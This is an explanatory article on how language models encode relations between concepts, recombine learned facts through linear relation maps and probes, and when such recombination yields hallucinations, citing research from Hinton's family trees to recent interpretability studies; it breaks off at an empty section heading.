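# How language models learn relations between concepts and recombine facts, and when this produces false claims

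## Facts, relations and the kinds of inference that join them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what a model states about the world appeared in the writing it learned from, but a model can also produce new statements through recombination, which means applying learned relations to known facts. For example, a model that has learned that someone lives in Paris can add that the person speaks French, even if no text mentioned that person's languages. Recombination lets a model answer questions that no document answers, but it also produces false statements that sound right.

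### How a model predicts text

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "Raul lives in the city of", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is fairly high for "Paris" or "Tokyo" and close to zero for "banana". The program then picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

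The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then updates. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the existing numbers, so information builds up from layer to layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. In the upper layers, the hidden state of "of", the last word in the Raul prompt, represents much more than that word, because it has to include whatever information the model will use to choose a city.

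At the top of the stack, the model compares this last hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, write the step roughly as follows:

score(Y) = C · V(Y)

P(Y) = exp(score(Y)) / sum of exp(score(Z)) over every token Z

Here C is the final hidden state, V(Y) is the list of numbers for a candidate token Y, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A candidate whose score is two points higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The formula has no term for whether the resulting sentence is true, so truth affects the probabilities only indirectly, through the training text that shaped the numbers.

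That shaping happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of texts. Companies use it to make models follow instructions, while researchers who study recombination use it to teach a model a few facts about made-up people. The researchers then know exactly what the model has read about those people, which they can rarely establish for subjects in the pretraining text.

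### Facts as triples

A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, for example (Paris, is in, France). The relation is the rule that links subjects to objects. Many subjects may share one object, as when "lives in" links each resident of Paris to Paris. The notation describes what a model can state, but the model stores its knowledge in its weights rather than in a table of triples.

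An example from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, shows what the notation is good for. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and that these same people speak French. It then learns that Raul lives in Paris, and nothing else about him. It concludes that Raul speaks French. Now suppose that the people it read about in Paris happened to code in Java, a programming language. It concludes that Raul codes in Java. Written as rules about any subject s, the two inferences are:

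(s, lives in, Paris) → (s, speaks, French)

(s, lives in, Paris) → (s, codes in, Java)

The two inferences have the same form: two facts go together for a number of people, and the model extends the second fact to a new person for whom it has read only the first. But living in Paris gives people a reason to speak French and no particular reason to code in Java, and the triples don't include this difference. Huang and colleagues found that five language models learned both kinds of rule from fine-tuning, though not equally well.

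### Recall, paraphrase, entailment and statistical inference

"The model knows that Raul lives in Paris" can mean several things. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) draws distinctions that help separate them. The simplest is recall, where a model that has read "Raul lives in Paris" completes "Raul lives in" with "Paris".

A paraphrase expresses the same triple in different words, as when the model states that Raul's home is in Paris or answers the question "Where does Raul live?" Models can fail at this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies until it reproduced them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero. Memorising a sentence was evidently not enough for the model to use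 the fact in another form. Results improved when the researchers varied the biographies in the pretraining text.

Entailment yields a new triple that must be true if the facts it rests on are true. For example, if Raul lives in Paris and Paris is in France, then Raul lives in France. If Raul has moved to Madrid, the inference is still valid, but its conclusion is false because the first premise is false.

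Statistical inference also yields a new triple, but it relies on a rule that holds usually rather than always. Mehri and Schütze imagine a woman, Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools, writes books in French and works in French-speaking institutions. No text states her native language. They argue that a model should still assume it is French, and each further fact about her makes that assumption safer but never certain.

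"Raul speaks French" is the same kind of inference as the one about Mary, although it is easy to mistake for an entailment. It would follow strictly only if everyone living in Paris spoke French, and some newcomers do not. Mehri and Schütze word their example of an entailment more carefully: John lives in Tokyo, Tokyo is in Japan and people in Japan speak Japanese, so people speak Japanese where John lives. It does not follow that John speaks Japanese. Researchers testing language models often ignore this difference, because they can make up people and stipulate that the rule has no exceptions.

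### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers have not agreed on a single working definition of hallucination, as *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges. Most of the disagreement that matters for recombination is over whether a hallucination is a false claim or an unsupported one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also mention a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is a statement not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for a definition of this second kind, based on whether a claim agrees with what the model had access to. They treat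 truth about the world as a separate question, which they call factuality.

A false claim can still be supported by a model's training data. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which therefore gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 this was false, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it followed from the training text. Bang and colleagues don't count the answer as a hallucination, although anyone who defines hallucination as a false claim would have to.

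The opposite case is the lucky guess. If one of the three birthdays had been correct, the model would still have had no basis for it. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, deliberately produced lucky guesses by giving the model Qwen3-32B small tables with one entry missing and a tool that could look it up. The missing entry could change the correct answer. In 21 of 64 such cases, the model gave a definite answer without the evidence it needed; ten of these answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. Grading only for correctness would have passed 54 of the 64 answers, although only 43 were supported by evidence. The evidence in this test belonged in the prompt rather than the training text, but a model that fills in a fact it never learned also lacks evidence for its answer, even when the answer is correct.

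A change in training method can also affect truth and source support differently. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with differentially private fine-tuning, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model. Human raters judged whether claims in the generated articles were true and whether the source article supported them. Among articles that an automatic fact-checker had scored low, the two models scored almost the same on truth, at 0.17 with privacy and 0.18 without. On support, the private model scored 0.09 and the ordinary one 0.19, a difference that measuring truth alone would not have shown. The sample was small, at 15 topics.

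Readers can check a claim's truth against an encyclopedia, but checking its support is harder because it requires the training text, which is vast and which developers often keep private. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that researchers have generally not established whether pretraining data contain the answers to all the questions in popular fact tests.

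A hallucination can be defined, broadly enough for both camps, as a specific claim by a model that is false or that nothing it learned supports. When only one of these applies, it is better to say which. "Raul codes in Java" is unsupported in any useful sense, since a coincidence among other people is no evidence about him, but it may be true. "Raul speaks French" is supported by a rule, but the rule has exceptions, so the claim could be false. Many authors would accept only claims that the model's training text states or entails, a standard that Mehri and Schütze think may be misguided.

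### Out-of-context reasoning

In all the versions of the Raul example, the model gets its premises from training, and the prompt contains only a question about Raul. Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training, without the facts or the reasoning steps appearing in the prompt or the answer. This excludes chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning steps before it answers.

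Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of the term in *Taken out of context*, crediting the phrase "out-of-context" to earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They contrasted it with in-context learning, where the prompt supplies the instructions or examples. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, including the statements that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?" A model had to reply in German to succeed, though the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed with a standard fine-tuning set. After the researchers added 300 paraphrases of each description, the models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company.

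Researchers differ over how much reasoning the term requires. Berglund and colleagues lean towards a strict usage, in which reaching the conclusion must take non-trivial reasoning, since their "sophisticated" form requires a non-obvious connection between the prompt and the training document. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied an inductive form, in which the training examples contain only hints of a piece of information and the model must state it without any chain of thought.

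Other authors define out-of-context reasoning more loosely. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, apply the term whenever a model fine-tuned on some facts also gets their implications right. Huang and colleagues extend it to any implication that a model draws by associating concepts, "even those without a causal link". This includes the Raul and Java example, which hardly counts as reasoning under the strict definition because the model only carries a coincidence over to one more person. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) uses a still looser definition, which only requires a model to recall a training fact that is absent from the prompt. Two papers that disagree about whether models can do out-of-context reasoning may therefore have tested different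 things.

### The kinds of recombination

Six kinds of recombination recur in the research, each with an error typical of it:

- Implication, from one relation to another (Raul lives in Paris, so he speaks French): the model turns a coincidence into a rule.
- Carry-over, from a newly learned fact to related answers about the same subject (a new city brings a new country): the related answer shifts to the wrong value, as when Peng and colleagues found that teaching a model that someone lives in Indianapolis pushed it towards India as the country.
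- Chaining, through an entity that two facts share (the birthplace of a book's author): the model can state both facts and still fails to join them.
- Reversal, from "A is B" to "B is A": the model cannot give the fact in the direction it did not read.
- Filling in a missing attribute, for a subject the model knows nothing about: it supplies a plausible invention, such as the constellation Scorpius for Bolo-03459, a star made up by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*.
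- Applying a general pattern, from most members of a kind to a particular one (birds fly, so this bird flies): the exception gets the rule's answer, and the penguin flies.

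## Relations as maps from subjects to answers

A model could store facts as a list with a separate entry for each triple, but then it could not give an answer for a subject whose entry was missing. It could instead learn one operation for each relation and apply it to every subject. An operation that maps Paris to France, Tokyo to Japan and Cairo to Egypt will also produce an answer for Lyon, even if no training text names Lyon's country. That answer will be right if the model has learned enough about Lyon from other text and the operation corresponds to "is in the country of" rather than to a similar relation.

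### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) taught a small neural network about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family had twelve members, and the two family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The trees and twelve relations, including "has father" and "has aunt", gave 104 questions, such as "Who are Colin's aunts?" Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and held out four.

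The input had one unit for each person and one for each relation, so it carried no information about which people were alike. The next layer had only six units for the person, and training determined what each of them represented. After 1,500 passes through the examples, one unit separated the English from the Italians, another represented a person's generation and another the branch of the family.

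Features like these let a single rule cover many facts. For example, if the relation is "has husband", the answer belongs to the same generation as the person in the question. Hinton called such rules micro-inferences. Each one narrows down the answer, and several together can single out one person, even for a question that was not in the training set.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights. It answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run and three in the other. It could not have done this just by learning which names tend to go together, because in training the person in each held-out question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one. Four questions is a very small test, however. In every case the network also showed a mild form of a typical error, slightly activating the person who holds the correct person's place in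 the wrong family's tree.

### Relations as matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) gave the idea a simpler mathematical form called linear relational embedding. Each concept is a vector (a list of numbers), and each relation is a matrix (a grid of numbers) that turns one vector into another. Multiplying the matrix for "has father" by the vector for Colin should give a vector close to the one for Colin's father.

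Their simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9, with additions and subtractions that wrap around, so that 9 plus 3 gives 2. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, the relation "plus 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It takes the digit 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7. The same rotation works for every digit, so there is no need to store "4 plus 3 is 7" as a separate fact. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the method found an equivalent arrangement and got all 90 right.

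For each known triple (a, R, b), training raises the probability of the correct answer b:

P(b) = exp(−|R·a − b|²) / sum of exp(−|R·a − v|²) over every concept v

The bars stand for distance, so a concept is more probable the closer it lies to R·a. Without the sum in the denominator, training would only pull R·a towards b, and it could succeed by shrinking every vector to zero, which would make all the answers identical. The formula for a language model's next-token probabilities has the same form, with dot products in place of distances.

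Paccanaro and Hinton also returned to the family trees, which contain 112 triples if each aunt and uncle counts separately. With 12 triples held out of training, the method got all 12 right. It could name Colin's two aunts when training had included neither fact. It had to learn the meaning of "has aunt" from other people's aunts, and Colin's place in the family from his other relatives. Earlier networks, including Hinton's, typically made one or two errors with only four triples held out. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) later extended the method to structures such as lists and trees.

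A larger test used 644 triples about 49 members of a real family. In most of the errors on held-out facts, the matrix for "brother of" represented "son of the parents of" instead. That relation gives all of a man's brothers, but it also gives the man himself.

The basic method also gave an answer to every question, even when the correct answer was not among the concepts it had learned. Paccanaro and Hinton proposed answering "don't know" when the nearest concept was further from the result than a learned threshold. In early experiments with the numbers up to 10, the result of 9 plus 3 was further than the threshold from every known number, and almost the same as the results of 10 plus 2 and 8 plus 4.

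### Word-vector analogies

Paccanaro and Hinton trained directly on triples, but in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found similar regularities in word vectors learned from ordinary text. Their network learned a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. In the best-known example, starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In this case, the relation between a male word and its female equivalent is a fixed difference, woman − man, added to the subject's vector.

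There is a well-known objection to this result. The usual test removes the three input words from the possible answers before it looks for the nearest word. Without that step, the nearest word is often "king" itself. Some made-up vectors show how this happens:

king = (5, 1), queen = (5, 3), man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 1.8)

king − man + woman = (5, 1.8)

The result is 0.8 away from "king" and 1.2 away from "queen", so the test gives the correct answer, "queen", only if it excludes "king". The arithmetic did move the point a small distance toward "queen", which means that the vectors contain some information about gender.

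The analogies also worked for only some relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts a debate over why. One limitation is that adding the same vector to the representation of every resident of Paris leaves those representations as far apart as before, although "speaks" should map nearly all of them to French. Multiplying by a matrix can remove the differences between them.

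### The linear relation map

Modern language models have dozens of layers, and nothing in their design requires them to compute a relation with one matrix. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single matrix and a constant nevertheless come close to what the layers compute together:

o ≈ Ws + b

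Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, taken from a fairly early or middle layer. In "Miles Davis plays the", that token belongs to "Davis". The output o is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W and the constant vector b are specific to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician.

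Hernandez and colleagues did not train W and b. They calculated them from the model itself, using eight example subjects for each relation:

1. Run the model on a prompt about one of the subjects, preceded by the other seven examples, and record s and o.
2. Calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed very slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, known as the Jacobian.
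3. Multiply this matrix by s and subtract the result from o. What remains is the constant for this subject.
4. Average the eight matrices to get W and the eight constants to get b.

The matrix from this procedure was too weak, so the researchers multiplied it by a number β, which they set to 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J. This raised the maps' average score from 0.43 to 0.59. With β at zero, a map gives the same answer for every subject, and the average score was 0.17.

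The score, called faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's most probable token matches the model's own. It measures whether the map imitates the model, so a faithful answer can be wrong if the model is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right, so in their results a faithful answer is also correct.

A map could match the model's answers without reflecting how the model produces them. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the maps to calculate what change to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" should turn the answer "trumpet" into "guitar". When they made that change, the model generated text saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They call the share of such edits that succeed "causality", and it averaged 0.81 across the relations.

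### A worked example

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J), but two are enough to show how a map works. Suppose that the first number in a city's hidden state is positive for French cities and negative for Japanese ones, and that the second number represents the city's size:

Paris = (2, 3), Lyon = (2, 1)

In the final hidden state, let the first number again represent location, while the second is positive for names of countries and negative for names of cities. The model compares this state with a vector for each of four possible answers:

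France = (1, 1), Japan = (−1, 1), Paris = (1, −1), Tokyo = (−1, −1)

For the prompt "Paris is in the country of", say the model's final state is (2, 2). Suppose also that raising the location number in s by 1 raises the location number in o by 1, and that nothing else in s makes a difference. Then W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the constant follows by subtraction:

W · Paris = (2, 0)

b = (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2)

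Now apply the map to Lyon, which played no part in the estimate:

W · Lyon + b = (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2)

The scores are 4 for France, 0 for Japan, 0 for Paris and −4 for Tokyo, which gives France a probability of about 96%. The matrix kept Lyon's location and dropped its size, and the constant moved the result towards the names of countries.

Addition alone would be less reliable. For example, a French village might have the hidden state (2, −3). Adding b gives (2, −1), for which Paris scores 3 and France only 1, because the village's small size affects the number that separates countries from cities. With the matrix, the result for the village is (2, 2), the same as for Lyon.

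Changing the constant to (0, −2) while keeping W the same produces a different relation, from a city to the capital of its country. Lyon now maps to (2, −2), and the answer is Paris. For a town the model knows nothing about, with the hidden state (0, 1), the original map gives (0, 2), and France and Japan each have a probability of about 49%. The map still produces the name of a country, even though nothing in its input favours one over the other.

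In real maps, too, the constant seems to determine which relation the answer belongs to, while the subject part, Ws, determines which subject it belongs to. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and estimated one map from country to capital and another from country to largest city. They then combined the constant from the capital map with the subject part from the largest-city map. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, as many as the intact capital map, while the constant alone gave none. The language model itself gave the correct capital for all 22, so even the intact map reproduced only about half of the model's correct answers.

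### Which relations fit

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts. They included facts about people, companies and places, common-sense knowledge such as the colours of fruit, grammatical relations, and stereotypes such as the gender that people associate with an occupation. Faithfulness was above 0.6 for almost half of the relations and close to zero for a few. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

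| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to its past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person to native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
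| Pokémon to its evolved form | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of those answers. The model has these facts despite the low score, so it must retrieve them in some way that a single matrix cannot reproduce. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with hundreds of possible names are too large to fit into one layer in linear form. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the comparatives have more possible answers than the evolved Pokémon but a far higher score.

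Rohweder and colleagues look to the subject, rather than the relation, to explain why some relations are linear. They gave the model OLMo-3-7B a neutral prompt, a name followed by "is known for", and estimated which words the name's hidden state makes most available. Then they checked how highly the answer to a specific question, such as the country's capital, ranked among those words. This ranking used no information about the relation, but it predicted fairly well which of 28 relations would have faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection). Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. On this account, a relation is linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, which is usually true of a country's capital but usually not of the name of a person's father.

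The account works less well at the extremes. A relation with only two possible answers, such as the gender of a first name, can have a faithful map even though nobody is "known for" it. Some scores are also too high because these tests check only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", so a map that produces this word is scored as correct without identifying any university.

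The maps can also return facts about the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, Rohweder and colleagues extracted words including "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The last tokens of a name seem to have the most influence on which person the model represents. If the model represents the wrong person, even an accurate map will return that person's attributes.

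A model can give a false answer even when it has retrieved the correct one into its hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time for GPT-J to finish. The model almost always repeated the falsehood, and its top answer was correct for only 2% of 11,891 prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the hidden state of the subject (here "England"), the map's top answer was correct for 54% of them.

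### Broad properties instead of exact relations

Storing an independent map for every relation would take a lot of space. The matrix for one relation in GPT-J contains 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or almost 17 million, and 47 such matrices contain about 788 million. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such a collection can be compressed.

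They used tensor networks, which are small blocks of numbers that multiply together to produce a much larger one. In the simpler of their two designs, three grids reduce the vectors for the subject, the relation and the object from 4,096 numbers to a few. A small three-dimensional block in the middle connects the three. Feeding in the vector for a relation gives the full matrix for that relation. If the reduced vectors have 100, 8 and 100 numbers, the size of the whole network is:

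4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968

Networks with fewer than a million numbers reproduced the facts better than the 47 separate matrices, which averaged 0.41. The comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers, whereas the method of Hernandez and colleagues derived each separate matrix from eight examples. Christ and colleagues also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answer rather than with the model's. The networks did less well on subjects held out from training, where they matched or beat always giving the relation's most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. Still, such strong compression would be hard to achieve if the maps had little in common.

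To find out what the maps share, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured one exact relation should fail on all the others. Many did, but some scored above 0.7. They then assembled 79 relations with more overlap in meaning, and the successes formed clear groups. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on the others' subjects. The occupation map did better on character traits than the map estimated from character traits. Another group contained relations whose answer is a country, whether the subject was a landmark, a city or a language. The same groups appeared in two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

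Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are property extractors. The map for "landmark is in country", for example, behaves more like "country of X", where X can be almost anything strongly linked to one country. Some relations grouped together for reasons that had less to do with meaning. The map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" begins like "tall". Relations such as "theorem named after mathematician" grouped together because the subject's name already contains the answer, so the map only has to copy it. Some relations that the researchers expected to group together, including several about age, did not.

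The networks could also produce maps for relations absent from their training, but only if a very similar relation had been present. In effect, they reused the map of the most similar relation. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on some relations of the form "number plus 6" or "number minus 13", a network produced maps for others of the same form with an average score of 0.96. These relations differ from one another in a regular way, much like Paccanaro and Hinton's rotations, whereas relations between people, places and companies generally do not.

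If a model relies on properties this broad, some of its wrong answers would probably have the right type but belong to the wrong relation. For example, a chef might have been born in Peru, hold Spanish citizenship and be famous for Japanese food. "Country of birth", "country of citizenship" and "country of cuisine" all have a country as the answer, and a map for "country of X" would give whichever country is most prominent in the chef's hidden state. That answer would sound plausible for all three relations but be wrong for at least two. This is a prediction from the results of Christ and colleagues, who did not examine the wrong answers. The closest observed case is in Paccanaro and Hinton's much smaller system, which confused "brother of" with "son of the parents of".

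There are two reasons not to expect such errors everywhere. First, in the experiment with capitals and largest cities, the constant could separate two relations with the same type of answer, at least some of the time. Second, a map only approximates the model, so where the map confuses two relations, the model's remaining, non-linear computation may still distinguish them, as it did for the ten capitals that the map missed.

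### How often a fact must appear in training

Merullo and colleagues investigated when linear maps form during pretraining. They used two versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training text and copies saved at different stages of training. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of training text. They estimated a map at eight stages, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They also examined the fully trained GPT-J.

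The average number of these joint occurrences was closely related to causality, with a correlation of 0.82. Counting only the subjects or only the objects gave lower correlations, of 0.66 and 0.59. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly linear when its causality is above 0.9. On average, relations reached that level once their subjects and objects had occurred together about this often:

- OLMo with 7 billion parameters: 1,000 times
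- GPT-J with 6 billion parameters: 2,000 times
- OLMo with 1 billion parameters: 4,000 times

A relation with enough joint occurrences usually had a good map at any stage of training, even the earliest. The larger models needed fewer occurrences than the small one, although three models are too few to establish a rule about size. The thresholds are averages over all the facts in a relation, so they do not mean that a model must read each fact a thousand times. A rare fact can belong to a relation whose other facts are common, and a map estimated from the common facts will then also apply to the rare one.

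Maps estimated from examples that the model got wrong worked about as well as those estimated from examples it got right, which suggests that a model can learn the relation separately from the individual facts. A model that names the wrong capital for a country may therefore be applying the right map to a poor representation of that country.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because showing this would have required pretraining models again on altered text, which was too expensive. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker connection in a later OLMo model. How often the subject and answer occur together had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, compared with 0.74 for their own measure of how prominent the answer is. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they used different models and scored the maps differently. The explanations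 are also compatible, since text that often mentions a country together with its capital could make the capital prominent.

Models can learn and recall facts well without a linear map. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality of the linear map for this relation was only 0.44. The stars and their constellations had occurred together 21 times on average. However, Mehri and Schütze found that linearity predicts which known facts a model can build new ones on, and Lu and colleagues found that it predicts hallucination.

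## Why some recalled facts support new inferences and others do not

A model that completes "Paris is located in" with "Europe" has recalled a fact, but it may still be unable to use that fact to make new inferences. Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot generalise from it in a given task. They hypothesised that facts are active when a simple linear calculation can compute the answer from the subject's hidden state.

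### Relabelling Europe as "crab"

To test this, researchers need new facts that depend on old ones and that the model cannot have read. Mehri and Schütze created such facts by assigning random new labels to the answers of a known relation. In the relation from a place to its continent, for example, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on sentences about a made-up novel in which places have animal emblems, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The sentences never mentioned continents or the relabelling rule.

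The test then covered places held out of fine-tuning, such as Munich. Since the labels were random, a model could reliably answer "crab" only by using something it already represented about Munich. Fine-tuning included each fact 80 times, in four wordings, and every model learned its training subjects perfectly, so failures on held-out subjects did not come from too little training.

The study covered 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each relation had at least five possible answers and at least five subjects for each answer. The relations ranged from familiar ones, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, to less familiar ones, such as which of five population bands a town falls into.

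### Measuring linearity with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. For each relation, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Run the model, before fine-tuning, on a prompt such as "Paris is located in", and record the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Compress each hidden state to 16 numbers, z, which capture the main differences between the subjects.
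3. Find a matrix W and a constant b so that Wz + b gives the correct answer the highest score.
4. Test the probe on subjects that played no part in fitting it, and subtract the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

The formula resembles the linear relation map, but the probe only has to choose among a relation's possible answers, and it is trained on the correct ones. A high score means that the answer can be extracted linearly at the subject's name, but it does not prove that the model itself extracts it this way.

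For each model, Mehri and Schütze then calculated how closely the probe's score for a relation tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects.

| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Correlation, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linearity, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linearity, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
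| Recall, controlling for linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls were the model's recall of the original relation, the number of possible answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large sample of pretraining text. Recall has some predictive value, but much of it arises because well-recalled relations also tend to be linear. The choice of animals as labels made little difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one model with labels from thirteen other categories, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

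### What the wrong labels reveal

Each wrong label stands for an answer in the original relation. If a model labels Munich "zebra", it has treated Munich as a place in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they stand for and compared them with several possible explanations. When more than one explanation fitted an error, they counted the error partly toward each.

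Of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for the same subject. When the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its subjects, the figure fell to 8.8%, so the match was not just due to some labels being popular. For the original model's own three highest-ranked answers, the figure was 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. A fine-tuned model's mistakes about a subject therefore match what the probe decodes from that subject's hidden state more often than shuffled answers do, although most errors need some other explanation.

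All of this evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments changed how linear a relation was. Some other property could make a relation both linear and easy to draw new inferences from. The probe and the fine-tuned model also learn to sort subjects into groups from the same examples, so a relation whose groups are easy to learn should score well on both measures. A causal test would have to change a relation's linearity without changing the model's recall of it.

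### Memorised biographies

Experiments that manipulate training text can show what makes a fact usable. In the best-known one, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, covering each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of these people and tested it on the others. With one biography per person, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wordings and sentence orders, it answered 96.6% correctly. Using a larger model and repeating the single biographies up to 1,350 times did not fix the low accuracy.

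Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33%, and their position in the text may help explain why. In the single biographies, the birth date always came straight after the name, while the employer came after four other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from hidden states at different points in the text. A probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

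The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, who went to this university, works at Meta". It had not linked the employer directly to the person's name, so a question containing only the name lacked the cues it relied on. After training on the five varied biographies, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. The model's accuracy on questions closely followed how well a probe could read the facts from the name alone. In this experiment, changing the text changed both how linearly the model encoded the facts and how well it could use them.

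However, not every fact needs several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their text had not changed and fine-tuning included no questions about them. Replacing the celebrities with a general English dataset did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, without any rewording. Training on varied biographies of some people, or on questions about them, seems to teach a model to store facts about other people in a usable form.

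### When rewording helps

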